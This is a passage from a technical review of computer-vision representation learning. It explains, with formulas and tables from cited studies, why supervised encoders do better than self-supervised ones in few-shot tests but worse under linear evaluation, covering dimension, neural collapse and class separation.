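| Any architecture or pretraining data | CLIP, ViT-L/14: 85.0, then 62.9 | MSN, ViT-L/7: 69.8, then 79.9 |

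All of these methods are self-supervised except CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions. The first four categories contain only encoders pretrained on ImageNet. Some margins are small. DINO leads MoCo-v3 by half a point among the ResNet-50s with all the labels, and MSN leads MUGS by 1.3 points among the large transformers with three labels per class. But in the three categories that compare the same or similar types of network and have the clearest few-shot winner, the gap with three labels per class ranges from 4.5 to 19.4 points.

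The trade-off tends to hold, but it has exceptions. Vision transformers have lower probe generalisation error than ResNets without higher usability error, so they do better with few labels and with many. A ViT-B/16 masked autoencoder does badly in both cases. It has a usability error of 20.4 points and reaches 66% accuracy with all the labels and 22% with three per class.

### Fewer dimensions from the same encoder

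Comparisons between encoders don't show whether the number of features causes the difference or is only correlated with it. Dubois and colleagues tested this by keeping each transformer's weights fixed and changing which of its outputs they passed to the classifier. A ViT-S/16, for example, produces a 384-number class token at each layer. Joining the class tokens from the last four layers gives the classifier 1,536 features, while using only the last gives it 384.

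| MUGS, ViT-S/16 | 1,536 features | 384 features |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all labels | 77.3 | 77.0 |
| Accuracy, 1% of labels | 62.9 | 66.6 |
| Accuracy, three per class | 49.6 | 57.9 |
| Classifier's error on its own training images | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| Probe generalisation error | 12.8 | 4.9 |

The shorter version scores 0.3 points lower with all the labels and 8.3 points higher with three per class. With all the labels, its classifier's training error is 7.8 points higher and its probe generalisation error is lower by about the same amount, so the two versions score almost the same. Reducing a larger encoder, OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14, from 1,280 to 1,024 features had a smaller effect in the same direction. Accuracy fell from 84.4% to 84.3% with all the labels and rose from 63.7% to 65.5% with three per class.

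Among encoders that differed only in the number of features, those with more features had lower usability error and higher probe generalisation error (the regression coefficients on the logarithm of the number of features were −3.9 and +3.8). For usability, Dubois and colleagues found that the number of features matters less than the effective dimension, which they measure as the rank of the features' correlation matrix, ignoring directions with almost no variation. For example, a 2,048-number output that varies in only 500 directions gives a linear classifier 500 usable dimensions.

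Kumar, Karhana and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction Revisited*, reduced the number of dimensions differently, by applying linear discriminant analysis to features from six frozen encoders, some supervised and some not. This method keeps the directions where the class averages differ most relative to the spread within classes, up to $C-1$ directions for $C$ classes. The researchers trained the same logistic regression on the full and reduced features. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two datasets of everyday categories, the reduction raised accuracy in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 4.5 points. On a dataset of 200 bird species, it lowered accuracy for all six encoders.

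The $d/n$ formula does not predict this pattern. Fewer dimensions should help most where labels are scarce, and the bird dataset has about 30 training images per class, against 500 for the other two. But cutting dimensions helps only if the discarded directions matter little for the task, and Kumar and colleagues attribute the loss to the subtle details that separate bird species, which a projection built from class averages can discard. The method also estimates its directions from the labels, which is unreliable with 30 images per class. Because they kept the classifier's settings fixed, a better-tuned penalty on the full features might have produced part of the gain without cutting dimensions.

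All 169 encoders learned without class labels, and the probes were fitted and tested on ImageNet, mostly on images that had also been used for pretraining. Dubois and colleagues call this overlap the main limitation of their method, because the estimates require the probe's training images to be part of the pretraining set. They used supervised networks only as baselines and to estimate the approximation error. Applying their result to a supervised encoder on Cars or Aircraft is therefore an inference, though a plausible one. Training on labels pulls the images of a class together, as Oh and Lee (2024) found in *On the Effectiveness of Supervision in Asymmetric Non-Contrastive Learning*, and compact classes should take fewer labels to learn. But the 2021 results suggest that the number of labels is not the only cause of the reversal.

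### Features that vary evenly or unevenly

The $d/n$ formula counts directions but ignores how much the features vary along each one. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) asked which distribution of features is best for a linear probe when the downstream task is unknown. They compared two sets of features with the same information and total variance, only one of which had equal variance in every direction. If the probe has a penalty on large weights, the uneven features give a more biased probe on at least one task. Without the penalty, they give weights that vary more from one training set to the next. For nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers, Balestriero and LeCun identified the isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same width in every direction, as the unique best distribution. Their pretraining method adds a loss term that pushes the features towards this shape, and a ViT-H/14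 trained with it reaches 79% on ImageNet under linear evaluation.

With an unpenalised probe, uneven feature variances make the fitted weights noisier without increasing the expected error on new images. The total variance of the weights is proportional to the sum of $1/v_k$, where $v_k$ is the variance of feature $k$. For two features, that sum is 2.0 if both variances are 1, and 5.6 if they are 1.8 and 0.2. The expected extra error on new images is $\sigma^2 d/n$ in both cases, because the badly estimated weight multiplies a feature that hardly varies.

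With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the probe keeps only a share of the ideal weight in direction $k$:

$$\frac{n v_k}{n v_k+\lambda}$$

If $\lambda=n$, the even features keep 50% in each direction, and the uneven ones keep 64% in the strong direction and 17% in the weak one. Uneven features therefore make a task easier if it depends on the strong direction and harder if it depends on the weak one. The sum of the shares, called the effective dimension, is a standard measure of how many weights a penalised probe effectively fits. It is 1.00 for the even features and 0.81 for the uneven ones.

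The case for even features thus depends on not knowing the task. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) describes the optimality as a worst-case guarantee, in that no other distribution gives a lower error on the least favourable task, and lists several 2026 papers that dispute it in settings where the theorem's assumptions fail. *MM-LeJEPA* (2026) states the assumption as a prior over tasks that favours no direction, and derives a different best distribution when the prior changes. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) reports that the features of trained LeJEPA encoders are not isotropic Gaussian, and that the added loss term can be small even when the features are far from that shape.

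Someone testing encoders on photographs of pets, cars and food knows in advance that the classes are kinds of object. An encoder whose features vary mainly in the directions that separate objects would have an advantage on these tasks, and the advantage would be largest when there are too few labels for a classifier to learn to use directions in which the features vary little.

### Why dimension can help a nearest-centroid classifier

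The $d/n$ formula does not cover the nearest-centroid classifier, which only averages features. *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) derives this classifier's error from the geometry of the classes, treating each class as an elliptical cloud in feature space with a centre and a radius $R_i$ along each axis.

Take two classes $a$ and $b$, $m$ labelled images of each, and a new image from class $a$. The classifier is right if the image is closer to the average of the $a$ images than to the average of the $b$ images. The difference between the two squared distances varies from one random draw of images to the next. Its mean divided by its standard deviation is the signal-to-noise ratio, whose main terms are

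$$\mathrm{SNR}_a=\frac{1}{2}\;\frac{\lVert\Delta x_0\rVert^2+\left(R_b^2/R_a^2-1\right)/m}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{D_a\,m}+\dfrac{\lVert\Delta x_0\cdot U_b\rVert^2}{m}+\lVert\Delta x_0\cdot U_a\rVert^2}}$$

The error is the probability that a standard bell curve exceeds this ratio. A ratio of 0 gives 50% error, 1 gives 16% and 2 gives 2.3%. Four properties of the classes determine it:

- **Signal**, $\lVert\Delta x_0\rVert^2$, is the squared distance between the two class centres divided by $R_a^2$, the total spread of class $a$.
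- **Bias**, $R_b^2/R_a^2-1$, compares the sizes of the two classes. The average of a few images from a widely spread class lands further from its true centre, so the classifier makes more errors on the larger class.
- **Dimension**, $D_a=(\sum_i R_i^2)^2/\sum_i R_i^4$, is the number of directions along which class $a$ varies appreciably. Two axes with squared radii of 5 and 5 give $D=2$, and squared radii of 9 and 1 give $D=1.2$.
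- **Overlap**, the terms with $U_a$ and $U_b$, measures how much the classes vary along the line that joins their centres.

If the classes are equal in size, with no overlap and a signal of 0.25, the formula reduces to $0.125\sqrt{mD}$, where $m$ is the number of labels per class and $D$ is the number of directions in which each class varies. With one label per class, the error is 35% if $D = 10$ and 23% if $D = 35$. With five labels, the errors are 19% and 5%.

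Dimension helps because the classifier's distances depend on how closely the new image's chance deviation lines up with that of each class average. If the class varies in only a few directions, the two deviations often line up, and the distances vary widely. If the same spread covers many directions, the deviations are nearly perpendicular, so their effect on the distances is small and steady. A fitted probe with little or no penalty is different because it must learn a weight for each direction and can fit chance patterns in the training images as if they were signal.

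The benefit depends on keeping the total spread the same. If the class instead gained 25 new directions of pure noise, each as wide as the original 10, its spread would rise 3.5-fold and the signal would fall from 0.25 to 0.07. With five labels per class, the error would rise from 19% to 32%. This may be why shorter features from MUGS can do better with few labels even though higher within-class dimension helps in the formula, since dropping the earlier layers' class tokens could remove more spread than signal. The two measures of dimension also differ, because $D_a$ describes variation inside one class and the effective dimension describes variation across all images.

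Sorscher and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 ImageNet classes that were not used in pretraining. A supervised ResNet-50 with a nearest-centroid classifier told pairs of these classes apart 92.0% of the time with one labelled image per class and 98.6% with five. The formula closely predicted which pairs gave more errors. Features within a class varied in about 35 of the 2,048 possible directions. An encoder pretrained without labels, using SimCLR, had broadly similar geometry, so the theory is useful for deciding what to measure but does not by itself imply that supervised features are better.

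St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) later applied the same measures to brain scans in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*. They found that differences in accuracy across most layers of neural networks came mainly from dimension, while differences across regions of human visual cortex came mainly from the distance between class centres. The network result compares layers, so it may not carry over to comparisons between the final features of two encoders.

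### Swapping the classifier on fixed features

As $m$ grows, most terms in the signal-to-noise formula vanish, and the ratio approaches

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\lVert\Delta x_0\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta x_0\cdot U_a\rVert}$$

A nearest-centroid classifier can keep making errors however many labels it has, even where a straight boundary would separate the classes perfectly. It uses only the class centres, whereas a fitted classifier can tilt its boundary to rely less on the direction in which the classes overlap.

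Sorscher and colleagues compared nearest-centroid, max-margin and nearest-neighbour classifiers on the same features from a supervised ResNet-50. The max-margin classifier fits the straight boundary that lies furthest from the closest training images, and the nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new image the label of the single closest training image. The nearest-centroid and max-margin classifiers performed about equally well up to about eight labelled images per class, and the max-margin classifier was better beyond that. The nearest-neighbour classifier was worse than both with small and moderate numbers of images. In theory, the number of images it needs to overtake the nearest-centroid classifier grows exponentially with the dimension $D$. Sorscher and colleagues fitted this crossover as $m=e^{D/10}$ images per class, or about 33 at $D=35$.

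Penalised logistic regression resembles the nearest-centroid rule at small $m$ because the best penalty is then strong. With a very strong penalty and equally many images per class, the fitted weights for each class point from the overall average of the features towards that class's average, which is the same direction the nearest-centroid rule uses. As the number of labels grows, the best penalty weakens and the two classifiers become less similar.

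The similarity at small $m$ would explain why changing the adaptation method barely reordered the encoders in Luo, Wu and colleagues' five-shot tasks. The separation at larger $m$ suggests that linear evaluation would favour self-supervised features if their useful information lies in directions where each class also varies a lot. Centroids would use that information poorly, but a classifier fitted on thousands of images could recover it. MoCo-v2's scores on Aircraft fit this explanation.

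The evidence is indirect because Sorscher and colleagues compared the classifiers on only two classes at a time, using one supervised network. Their comparison shows when the classifiers differ, but not whether that difference changes the ranking of supervised and self-supervised encoders. Testing this would require running both classifiers on both kinds of features at the label counts used in linear evaluation.

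### The number of classes

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the number of classes. Sorscher and colleagues used two classes; Luo, Wu and colleagues used five; and Dubois and colleagues used 1,000. A small calculation shows that changing the number of classes could reverse a ranking even if the features, the classifier and the labels per class stayed the same.

In a nearest-centroid classifier, the distance from an image to a class's centroid does not depend on which other classes are in the test. For each Cars test image, let $k$ be the number of the 195 wrong car models whose centroids are closer to the image than the right model's. With all 196 models in the test, the classifier is correct only if $k=0$. In a 5-way episode, which includes four wrong models drawn at random, it is correct if none of the four is among those $k$.

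Both encoders in the table below are invented.

| | Images with $k=0$ | $k$ for the other images | Accuracy, 196 classes | Accuracy, 5 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder P | 45% | 5 | 45% | 95% |
| Encoder Q | 60% | 40 | 60% | 76% |

For an image with $k=5$, the four wrong car models in an episode include none of the five closer rivals about 90% of the time. With $k=40$, this falls to about 40%. Encoder P gets fewer cars exactly right, but its mistakes are near misses, which 5-way episodes usually score as correct. The full test counts every mistake the same, however close it was. A car's closest rival is always present in the full test but appears in only about 2% (4 in 195) of the episodes that test that car.

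More classes can also require more dimensions. Dubois and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if pretraining sorts images into $C$ clusters, a linear classifier can reproduce every labelling of those clusters only if the effective dimension is at least $C-1$, so five clusters need four dimensions and 196 need 195. Real tasks need far fewer dimensions than this worst case, since even two are enough for many classes arranged around a circle. But features concentrated in a few directions have less room to keep similar classes apart.

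Running the nearest-centroid classifier on all 196 car models, with the 2021 encoders and 20 labelled images of each model, would show directly how much of the Cars reversal comes from the number of classes alone. This test would need no new pretraining.

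## What training on labels does to features

Linear and few-shot evaluation differ in the number of labels, the classifier and the number of classes. Supervised and self-supervised features also differ, because supervised training rewards an encoder for giving similar features to images that share a label. This makes new classes that resemble the training classes easy to learn from a few examples, but the features may lose details that a classifier trained on thousands of labels could have used.

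### How cross-entropy moves an image's features

During supervised training, the temporary final layer scores class $k$ with a weight vector $w_k$, and the network turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$. For an image with label $y$, the cross-entropy loss falls fastest if the image's features move in the direction

$$(1-p_y)\,w_y-\sum_{k\neq y}p_k\,w_k$$

The first term pulls the features towards $w_y$. This vector is the same for all of the roughly 1,300 training images in the class, so their features all move towards the same place. The second term pushes the features away from the weight vectors of the other classes, most strongly from those of classes that the network confuses with $y$. Both terms shrink as $p_y$ approaches 1.

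Suppose two classes have weight vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and an image of the first class has features (0.5, 3). The network gives the right class a probability of 0.73, and the loss pushes the features in the direction (0.54, 0), with no push on the second feature. If the second feature records the colour of a car, the loss is the same whether or not the network keeps that feature, and weight decay may gradually erase it.

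Contrastive training uses no labels, so it pushes apart the features of any two photographs, including two of convertibles. The features must therefore retain something that distinguishes one convertible from another.

### Measuring how compact a class is

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, measure class separation with cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two feature vectors:

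$$R^2=1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between two images of the same class, and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average distance between any two images. $R^2$ is 0 if classes are no more compact than the dataset as a whole, and 1 if the features of all images in a class point in the same direction. A ResNet-50 trained with ordinary cross-entropy has an $R^2$ of 0.349 on the ImageNet training images, so two images of the same class are on average 65% as far apart as two images picked at random.

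A related measure compares two classes at a time. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, define the class-distance normalised variance as

$$V=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_1+\mathrm{Var}_2}{2\,\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2}$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average features of the two classes, and each variance is the mean squared distance of a class's images from their own average.

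A low $V$ makes a nearest-centroid classifier accurate from few examples. In this example, the centres of two classes lie 10 units apart on a line, and the images of each class are scattered around its centre in a bell curve. The last three columns give the classifier's error for different numbers of labels per class.

| Standard deviation of each class | $V$ | One label | Five labels | Unlimited labels |
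|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.1% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 25% | 17% | 16% |
| 10 | 1 | 42% | 34% | 31% |

In the first row, a single image usually lies within 2 units of its class centre, while the boundary between the classes is about 5 units away, so one labelled image per class is enough to put the boundary in nearly the right place. In the last row, a class's one labelled image can easily lie closer to the other class's centre.

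For $k$ classes with $n$ labels each, Galanti and colleagues prove that the average error is at most $16(k-1)V(1+1/n)$ if every pair of classes has the same $V$. With five classes and 20 labels per class, this bound is about $67V$, which is below the 80% error of random guessing only if $V$ is below 0.012. If the images of each class spread equally in all $p$ directions of feature space, the bound tightens to $16(k-1)V(1/p+1/n)$. With a ResNet-50's 2,048 features, this is about $3.2V$, so a $V$ of 0.05 guarantees an error of at most about 16%.

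### Neural collapse and new classes

Supervised training can drive $V$ close to zero on the classes it trains on. Papyan and colleagues described this pattern in 2020 and called it neural collapse. As training continues, the features of each class shrink towards a single point, and the points spread out until they are equally far apart. The weight vectors of the final layer line up with the class averages, and the network eventually classifies images as a nearest-centroid rule would.

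Few-shot evaluation uses classes that the network never trained on. Galanti and colleagues show that the collapse should carry over to these classes if they come from the same distribution as the pretraining classes and there are enough pretraining classes. They tested this by training small convolutional networks on between 5 and 60 classes from one dataset and measuring $V$ on other classes from the same dataset. With more pretraining classes, $V$ rose on the pretraining classes, because the task was harder, but fell on the new ones, and accuracy with five labels per class improved. Except on a dataset of handwritten characters, $V$ remained considerably larger on the new classes than on the pretraining classes, so the collapse carried over only in part.

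These results explain why supervised features do well in few-shot tests on classes similar to those seen in training. They do not guarantee good performance on very different classes, such as skin lesions, because the proof assumes that old and new classes come from the same distribution.

### Spread that matters and spread that does not

$V$ adds up the variance in every direction, but with accurate centroids, only the variance along the line between two class centres can push an image across the boundary. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, therefore use a directional version. If $u$ is the unit vector from one class centre to the other, $d$ the distance between them and $\Sigma_1$ the covariance of the first class, then

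$$\tilde V=\frac{u^\top\Sigma_1 u}{d^2}$$

In the first row of the table, the centres are 10 units apart and each class has a standard deviation of 2 along the line between them. Suppose we add 100 directions that are useless for telling the classes apart, and both classes vary with a standard deviation of 3 in each. $\tilde V$ is still 0.04, but $V$ rises to about 9.

| Labels per class | Error without the extra directions | Error with them |
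|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 38% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 22% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Unlimited | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The extra spread makes centroids computed from a few images inaccurate, and averaging more images gradually removes the error. The two sets of features contain equally good information about the classes, but a nearest-centroid classifier needs far more labels to use the set with more spread.

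Self-supervised features appear to resemble the second set. Luthra and colleagues trained models with four self-supervised methods, including SimCLR and masked autoencoders, on Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. During training, $\tilde V$ fell from between 0.5 and 2 to between about 0.03 and 0.13, while the ordinary measure fell only modestly and sometimes rose temporarily. Their bound on the nearest-centroid error has the same structure as the example. Its leading term is about $4\tilde V$, and the remaining terms grow with the total variance and shrink as labels are added.

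An encoder trained on labels could therefore be more accurate with five labels per class because it is compact in every direction, yet less accurate with thousands if a self-supervised encoder has a smaller $\tilde V$ for the classes being tested. But Luthra and colleagues measured only encoders trained without class labels, and they checked the bound on binary tasks that used ImageNet classes, so any such difference between the 2021 encoders on Cars or Aircraft is an inference.

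### Nine ways to train on the same labels

The best evidence that compact classes can hurt transfer comes from Kornblith and colleagues. They trained eight ResNet-50s on ImageNet with each of nine losses, then tested how well the frozen features transferred to eight other datasets.

Softmax is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Five of the alternatives modify it slightly:

- label smoothing sets the training target for the correct class a little below 100%;
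- dropout randomly switches off features before the final layer;
- extra L2 puts a stronger penalty on the final layer's weights;
- the logit penalty discourages large scores;
- logit normalisation rescales each image's scores to a fixed length.

Cosine softmax scores each class by the cosine similarity between its weight vector and the features, divided by a setting called the temperature. The sigmoid loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and squared error penalises the squared difference between each class's score and its target.

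The table orders the losses by class separation. The Cars and Pets columns give linear evaluation accuracy, and the last column gives the average accuracy over all eight datasets after full fine-tuning.

| Loss | Class separation | ImageNet | Cars, linear | Pets, linear | Fine-tuned average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.349 | 77.0 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 77.6 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
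| Sigmoid | 0.427 | 77.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 86.3 |
| Dropout | 0.461 | 77.5 | 54.7 | 92.6 | 86.4 |
| Logit normalisation | 0.517 | 77.8 | 45.4 | 92.0 | 85.2 |
| Extra L2 | 0.572 | 77.7 | 50.3 | 92.4 | 86.4 |
| Logit penalty | 0.601 | 77.7 | 48.3 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 77.9 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 85.6 |

Every alternative loss separated the classes more than softmax did, and all but squared error beat softmax on ImageNet by a statistically significant margin. But softmax features transferred best on most datasets. Cosine softmax, for example, was 0.9 points more accurate than softmax on ImageNet but 23.6 points less accurate on Cars. Across the nine losses, greater class separation went with lower average linear transfer accuracy (rank correlation −0.93).

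A second experiment varied only the temperature of cosine softmax. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.08 increased class separation from 0.236 to 0.770 and cut linear accuracy on Cars from 62.9% to 25.7%. ImageNet accuracy rose from 74.9% to 77.6% by a temperature of 0.04 and then stayed flat, while Cars accuracy fell another 19 points. Because only one setting of the loss changed, this is stronger evidence than the comparison between losses.

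Greater class separation helps when the downstream classes are the pretraining classes. Kornblith and colleagues fitted a new linear classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes on 40,000 images that the networks had not trained on. Features with more class separation did better, and softmax features did worst. They describe the more separated features as "overfit" to the pretraining classes, as opposed to the pretraining images. Class overlap also explains why label smoothing raised accuracy on Pets from 92.0% to 92.9%. Of the 37 breeds in Pets, 25 are ImageNet classes, and translating an ImageNet classifier's predictions into breeds gives 71.2% accuracy.

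The comparison also depends on the classifier. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test with a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which relies on distances between features. Label smoothing then beat softmax on Pets by 2.7 points instead of 0.9. It also moved ahead on SUN397 and the bird dataset Birdsnap, where it had trailed under linear evaluation, and its deficit on Cars shrank from 5.5 points to 1.6. More compact classes look better when the classifier depends on distances. This is not a few-shot result, because the neighbours came from the full training sets. The few-shot evidence is mixed. Kornblith and colleagues cite one study in which a regulariser that increased class separation improved few-shot accuracy, and another in which a loss that reduced separation improved it.

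### Why fine-tuning hides the difference

After full fine-tuning, the nine losses gave almost the same results. The best average was 0.2 points above softmax, a difference that was not statistically significant. On Cars, where linear accuracy had ranged from 15.3% to 60.3%, the fine-tuned networks all scored between 91.2% and 91.8%. SUN397 was an exception, with cosine softmax reaching 56.9% and softmax 63.4%.

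Kornblith and colleagues traced the similarity to where in the network the losses act. They compared networks layer by layer using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same images. The early and middle layers were similar whatever the loss, and consistent differences appeared only in the last third. In the final feature layer, softmax networks had 92.8% of their outputs above zero, while networks trained with logit normalisation, cosine softmax or squared error had less than 25% above zero. Fine-tuning changes these late layers considerably, so it can undo what the loss did to them, whereas a linear probe uses them unchanged.

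The experiment shows that the gap between supervised and self-supervised encoders can depend on how the supervised network was trained. The choice of loss alone changed the Cars score by 45 points, more than three times the 13.7 points by which the supervised network trailed DeepCluster-v2 in linear evaluation in 2021. Because all nine losses use labels, the experiment does not show that class separation explains the gap.

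### When collapse hurts and when it does not

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) found a similar trade-off across the layers of a convolutional network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. More collapsed layers were better at detecting images from unfamiliar classes (correlation 0.77), but probes trained on new datasets did worse with their features (−0.60). Depth may explain part of this, because later layers are both more collapsed and more specialised. Harun and colleagues also reduced collapse directly, by adding a loss term that pushes each image's features away from those of its nearest neighbour, and moved the collapse into extra layers that they discard before transfer.

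*When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Li and colleagues that preventing some within-class collapse during pretraining improves transfer.

*Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) disputes how general the problem is, arguing that the trade-off arises in coarse-to-fine transfer, where the downstream classes subdivide a pretraining class, and that collapse in the final layer is compatible with strong transfer from a large dataset to smaller ones. Cars fits the coarse-to-fine description, but the results for the nine losses are harder to explain this way. CIFAR-10's ten classes, such as "bird" and "automobile", are broader than ImageNet's, yet cosine softmax still scored 2.5 points below softmax on CIFAR-10.

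### Using labels without pulling classes together

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes Instance Discrimination Good for Transfer Learning?*, argue that supervised pretraining loses information because it trains the network to give all images of a class similar features. To see what the features retain, they trained a second network to produce images whose features matched the original's at the last convolutional stage of a ResNet-50. Images rebuilt from contrastive features were complete and had objects at the right position and size, though the colours were often wrong, while those rebuilt from supervised features were missing large regions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that supervised networks encode the most distinctive part of an object and drop the rest.

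Ericsson and colleagues later ran a similar reconstruction test on their fourteen encoders, using images from 15 datasets. The supervised network's reconstructions were closer to the originals on a perceptual measure and had much cleaner colour than the others. The perceptual measure relies on another network trained on ImageNet labels, which may favour supervised features, but the colour errors were simple pixel differences. Contrastive features lost colour in both studies, but the results conflict on whether supervised features lose more overall, so reconstruction is weak support for the argument.

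A direct test is to use the labels without the assumption. Zhao and colleagues modified MoCo's contrastive loss, in which $q_i$ and $k_i$ are the features of two altered copies of image $i$. Their exemplar loss uses the labels $y$ only to decide which other images to push away:

$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log\frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_i/\tau)}{\exp(q_i^\top k_i/\tau)+\sum_{y_j\neq y_i}\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\tau)}$$

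The sum leaves out images of the same class, so nothing pushes two convertibles apart or pulls them together. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much weight the most similar images get.

They tested the loss on Mini-ImageNet by pretraining a ResNet-18 on 64 classes and then fitting a linear classifier on the frozen features for five new classes at a time.

| Pretraining | 64 pretraining classes | New classes, one label each | New classes, five labels each |
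|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised cross-entropy | 83.6 | 54.6 ± 0.8 | 74.5 ± 0.7 |
| MoCo-v2, no labels | 75.3 | 52.1 ± 0.7 | 73.3 ± 0.6 |
| Exemplar loss | 79.9 | 55.3 ± 0.8 | 77.2 ± 0.6 |

The exemplar network did worse than the supervised one on the pretraining classes and better on the new ones. Its lead on the new classes was within the error margins with one label per class and 2.7 points with five. The supervised network's lead over MoCo-v2 shrank from 2.5 points with one label to 1.2 with five. Both changes are roughly what one would expect if compact classes help most when there are very few examples to average.

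The comparison does not isolate the assumption, because the exemplar network also differs from the supervised one in its loss and in the rest of MoCo's training procedure. Comparing the exemplar network with MoCo-v2 better isolates the effect of labels. The exemplar loss raised linear accuracy on ImageNet from MoCo-v2's 67.5% to 68.9%, still far below the 77.3% of ordinary supervised training.

Results on faces show the loss of information more clearly. Zhao and colleagues pretrained encoders on celebrity photographs and then fine-tuned them to locate five facial landmarks, such as the corners of the mouth. Encoders pretrained to recognise identity had an error of 6.3%, compared with 5.8% for both MoCo-v2 and the exemplar loss. Training a network to give every photograph of a person the same features probably encourages it to ignore head pose, which landmark prediction depends on.

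### Adding labels to a self-supervised encoder

Nayman, Golbert and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better*, trained self-supervised ResNet-50s further on ImageNet labels, updating the encoder once for every $T$ updates of the classifier on top. A smaller $T$ lets the labels change the encoder more.

For MoCo-v2, going from $T=4$ to $T=1$ raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 78.7%, but lowered linear accuracy on Cars from 57.0% to 52.7% and on Aircraft from 41.3% to 35.8%. MoCo-v2 trained without labels scored 43.9% on Aircraft. For SwAV at $T=4$, linear accuracy on a dataset of 555 bird categories rose from 53.3% to 65.7%, accuracy on Aircraft rose by 1.4 points, and accuracy on Cars fell by 1.2 points. ImageNet has dozens of bird classes, so a model trained on its labels plausibly learns distinctions that help with birds.

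Nayman and colleagues attribute good transfer to feature diversity, which they estimate from how varied a network's weight vectors are. Across 40 encoders, the product of this estimate and ImageNet accuracy had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with transfer, and it predicted transfer much better than class separation did. The comparison is a little uneven because only their score includes ImageNet accuracy. They also concede that rescaling the weights can raise measured diversity without changing what the network does. Still, their results suggest that compactness is only one of the properties that decide how well features transfer.

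### Do Cars and Aircraft fit this explanation?

If supervised training makes each pretraining class compact, the resulting features should be bad at telling car models apart. ImageNet has only about ten classes of car, such as "convertible" and "minivan", so training pulls the features of many different models together. The poor linear score of supervised features on Cars is consistent with this, but the argument alone does not explain why they win the few-shot test on the same dataset.

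One possible reason is that most confusions between similar classes cause no errors in 5-way episodes, as the invented encoders P and Q illustrated. If 200 car models were divided evenly among ten body types, an encoder that always recognised the body type but guessed among models of the same type would be right 5% of the time in the full test. In a 5-way episode, none of the other four models would share the car's body type 67% of the time, and overall the encoder would be right 83% of the time. The supervised network's actual few-shot score on Cars was 82.7%. The match is a coincidence, because a network that recognised only body types could not have reached the supervised network's 44.9% in the full test. But the calculation shows that a network can have a few-shot score above 80% without being able to tell similar cars apart.

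Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) give this idea some theoretical support in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, which analyses a two-layer network after one step of training on labelled classes. In this setting, the more a new class resembles the training data, the more compact its features become. Two new classes that resemble different training classes move further apart, while two that resemble the same training class become harder to separate. In the Cars example, a convertible and a minivan would become easier to distinguish, and two convertibles harder.

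Yoo and colleagues also tested the prediction on deep networks, using datasets of cars, birds, products and clothing. For each test image, they checked whether the image with the closest features belonged to the same class. Removing new classes that fell on the same training class as another new class raised accuracy by 2.3 points more than removing the same number of classes at random. Removing these colliding classes was better in 83% of comparisons, although the difference ranged from 6 points worse to 12.7 points better. Drawing five car models at random should also remove most of these collisions, but they did not use few-shot episodes or compare supervised with self-supervised encoders.

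The few-shot result on Aircraft fits this explanation less well. ImageNet puts passenger jets in a single class, "airliner", so supervised training should make many of the hundred aircraft variants hard to tell apart, even when an episode contains only five. Yet the supervised network did best on that test.

Compactness in irrelevant directions might explain the results on both datasets. If supervised training removes variation in background and viewpoint, centroids from 20 images would be more accurate, whether or not the five classes are similar. Neither explanation has direct support, since Ericsson and colleagues drew their classes at random and did not measure $V$ or $\tilde V$. Episodes with five car classes of the same body type would help separate the explanations. In those episodes, the supervised lead should largely disappear if it comes from coarse differences between random classes,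 but remain if it comes from more accurate centroids.

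## Why closeness to the pretraining labels matters, and why textures fare worse

In the 2021 comparison, the supervised encoder scored highest on most few-shot tests with everyday photographs but not on the four distant datasets, which differ from ImageNet in viewpoint and colour as well as in their classes. Isolating the effect of unfamiliar classes requires a test that changes the classes but keeps the same kind of photograph.

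### Classes at measured distances from ImageNet

Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2020) built such a test in *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*. They used ImageNet-21K, the full collection of 14 million photographs in 21,841 classes, including the usual 1,000. Their benchmark, ImageNet-CoG (for "concept generalisation"), has five sets of 1,000 new classes, L1 to L5, each further in meaning from the usual classes than the one before.

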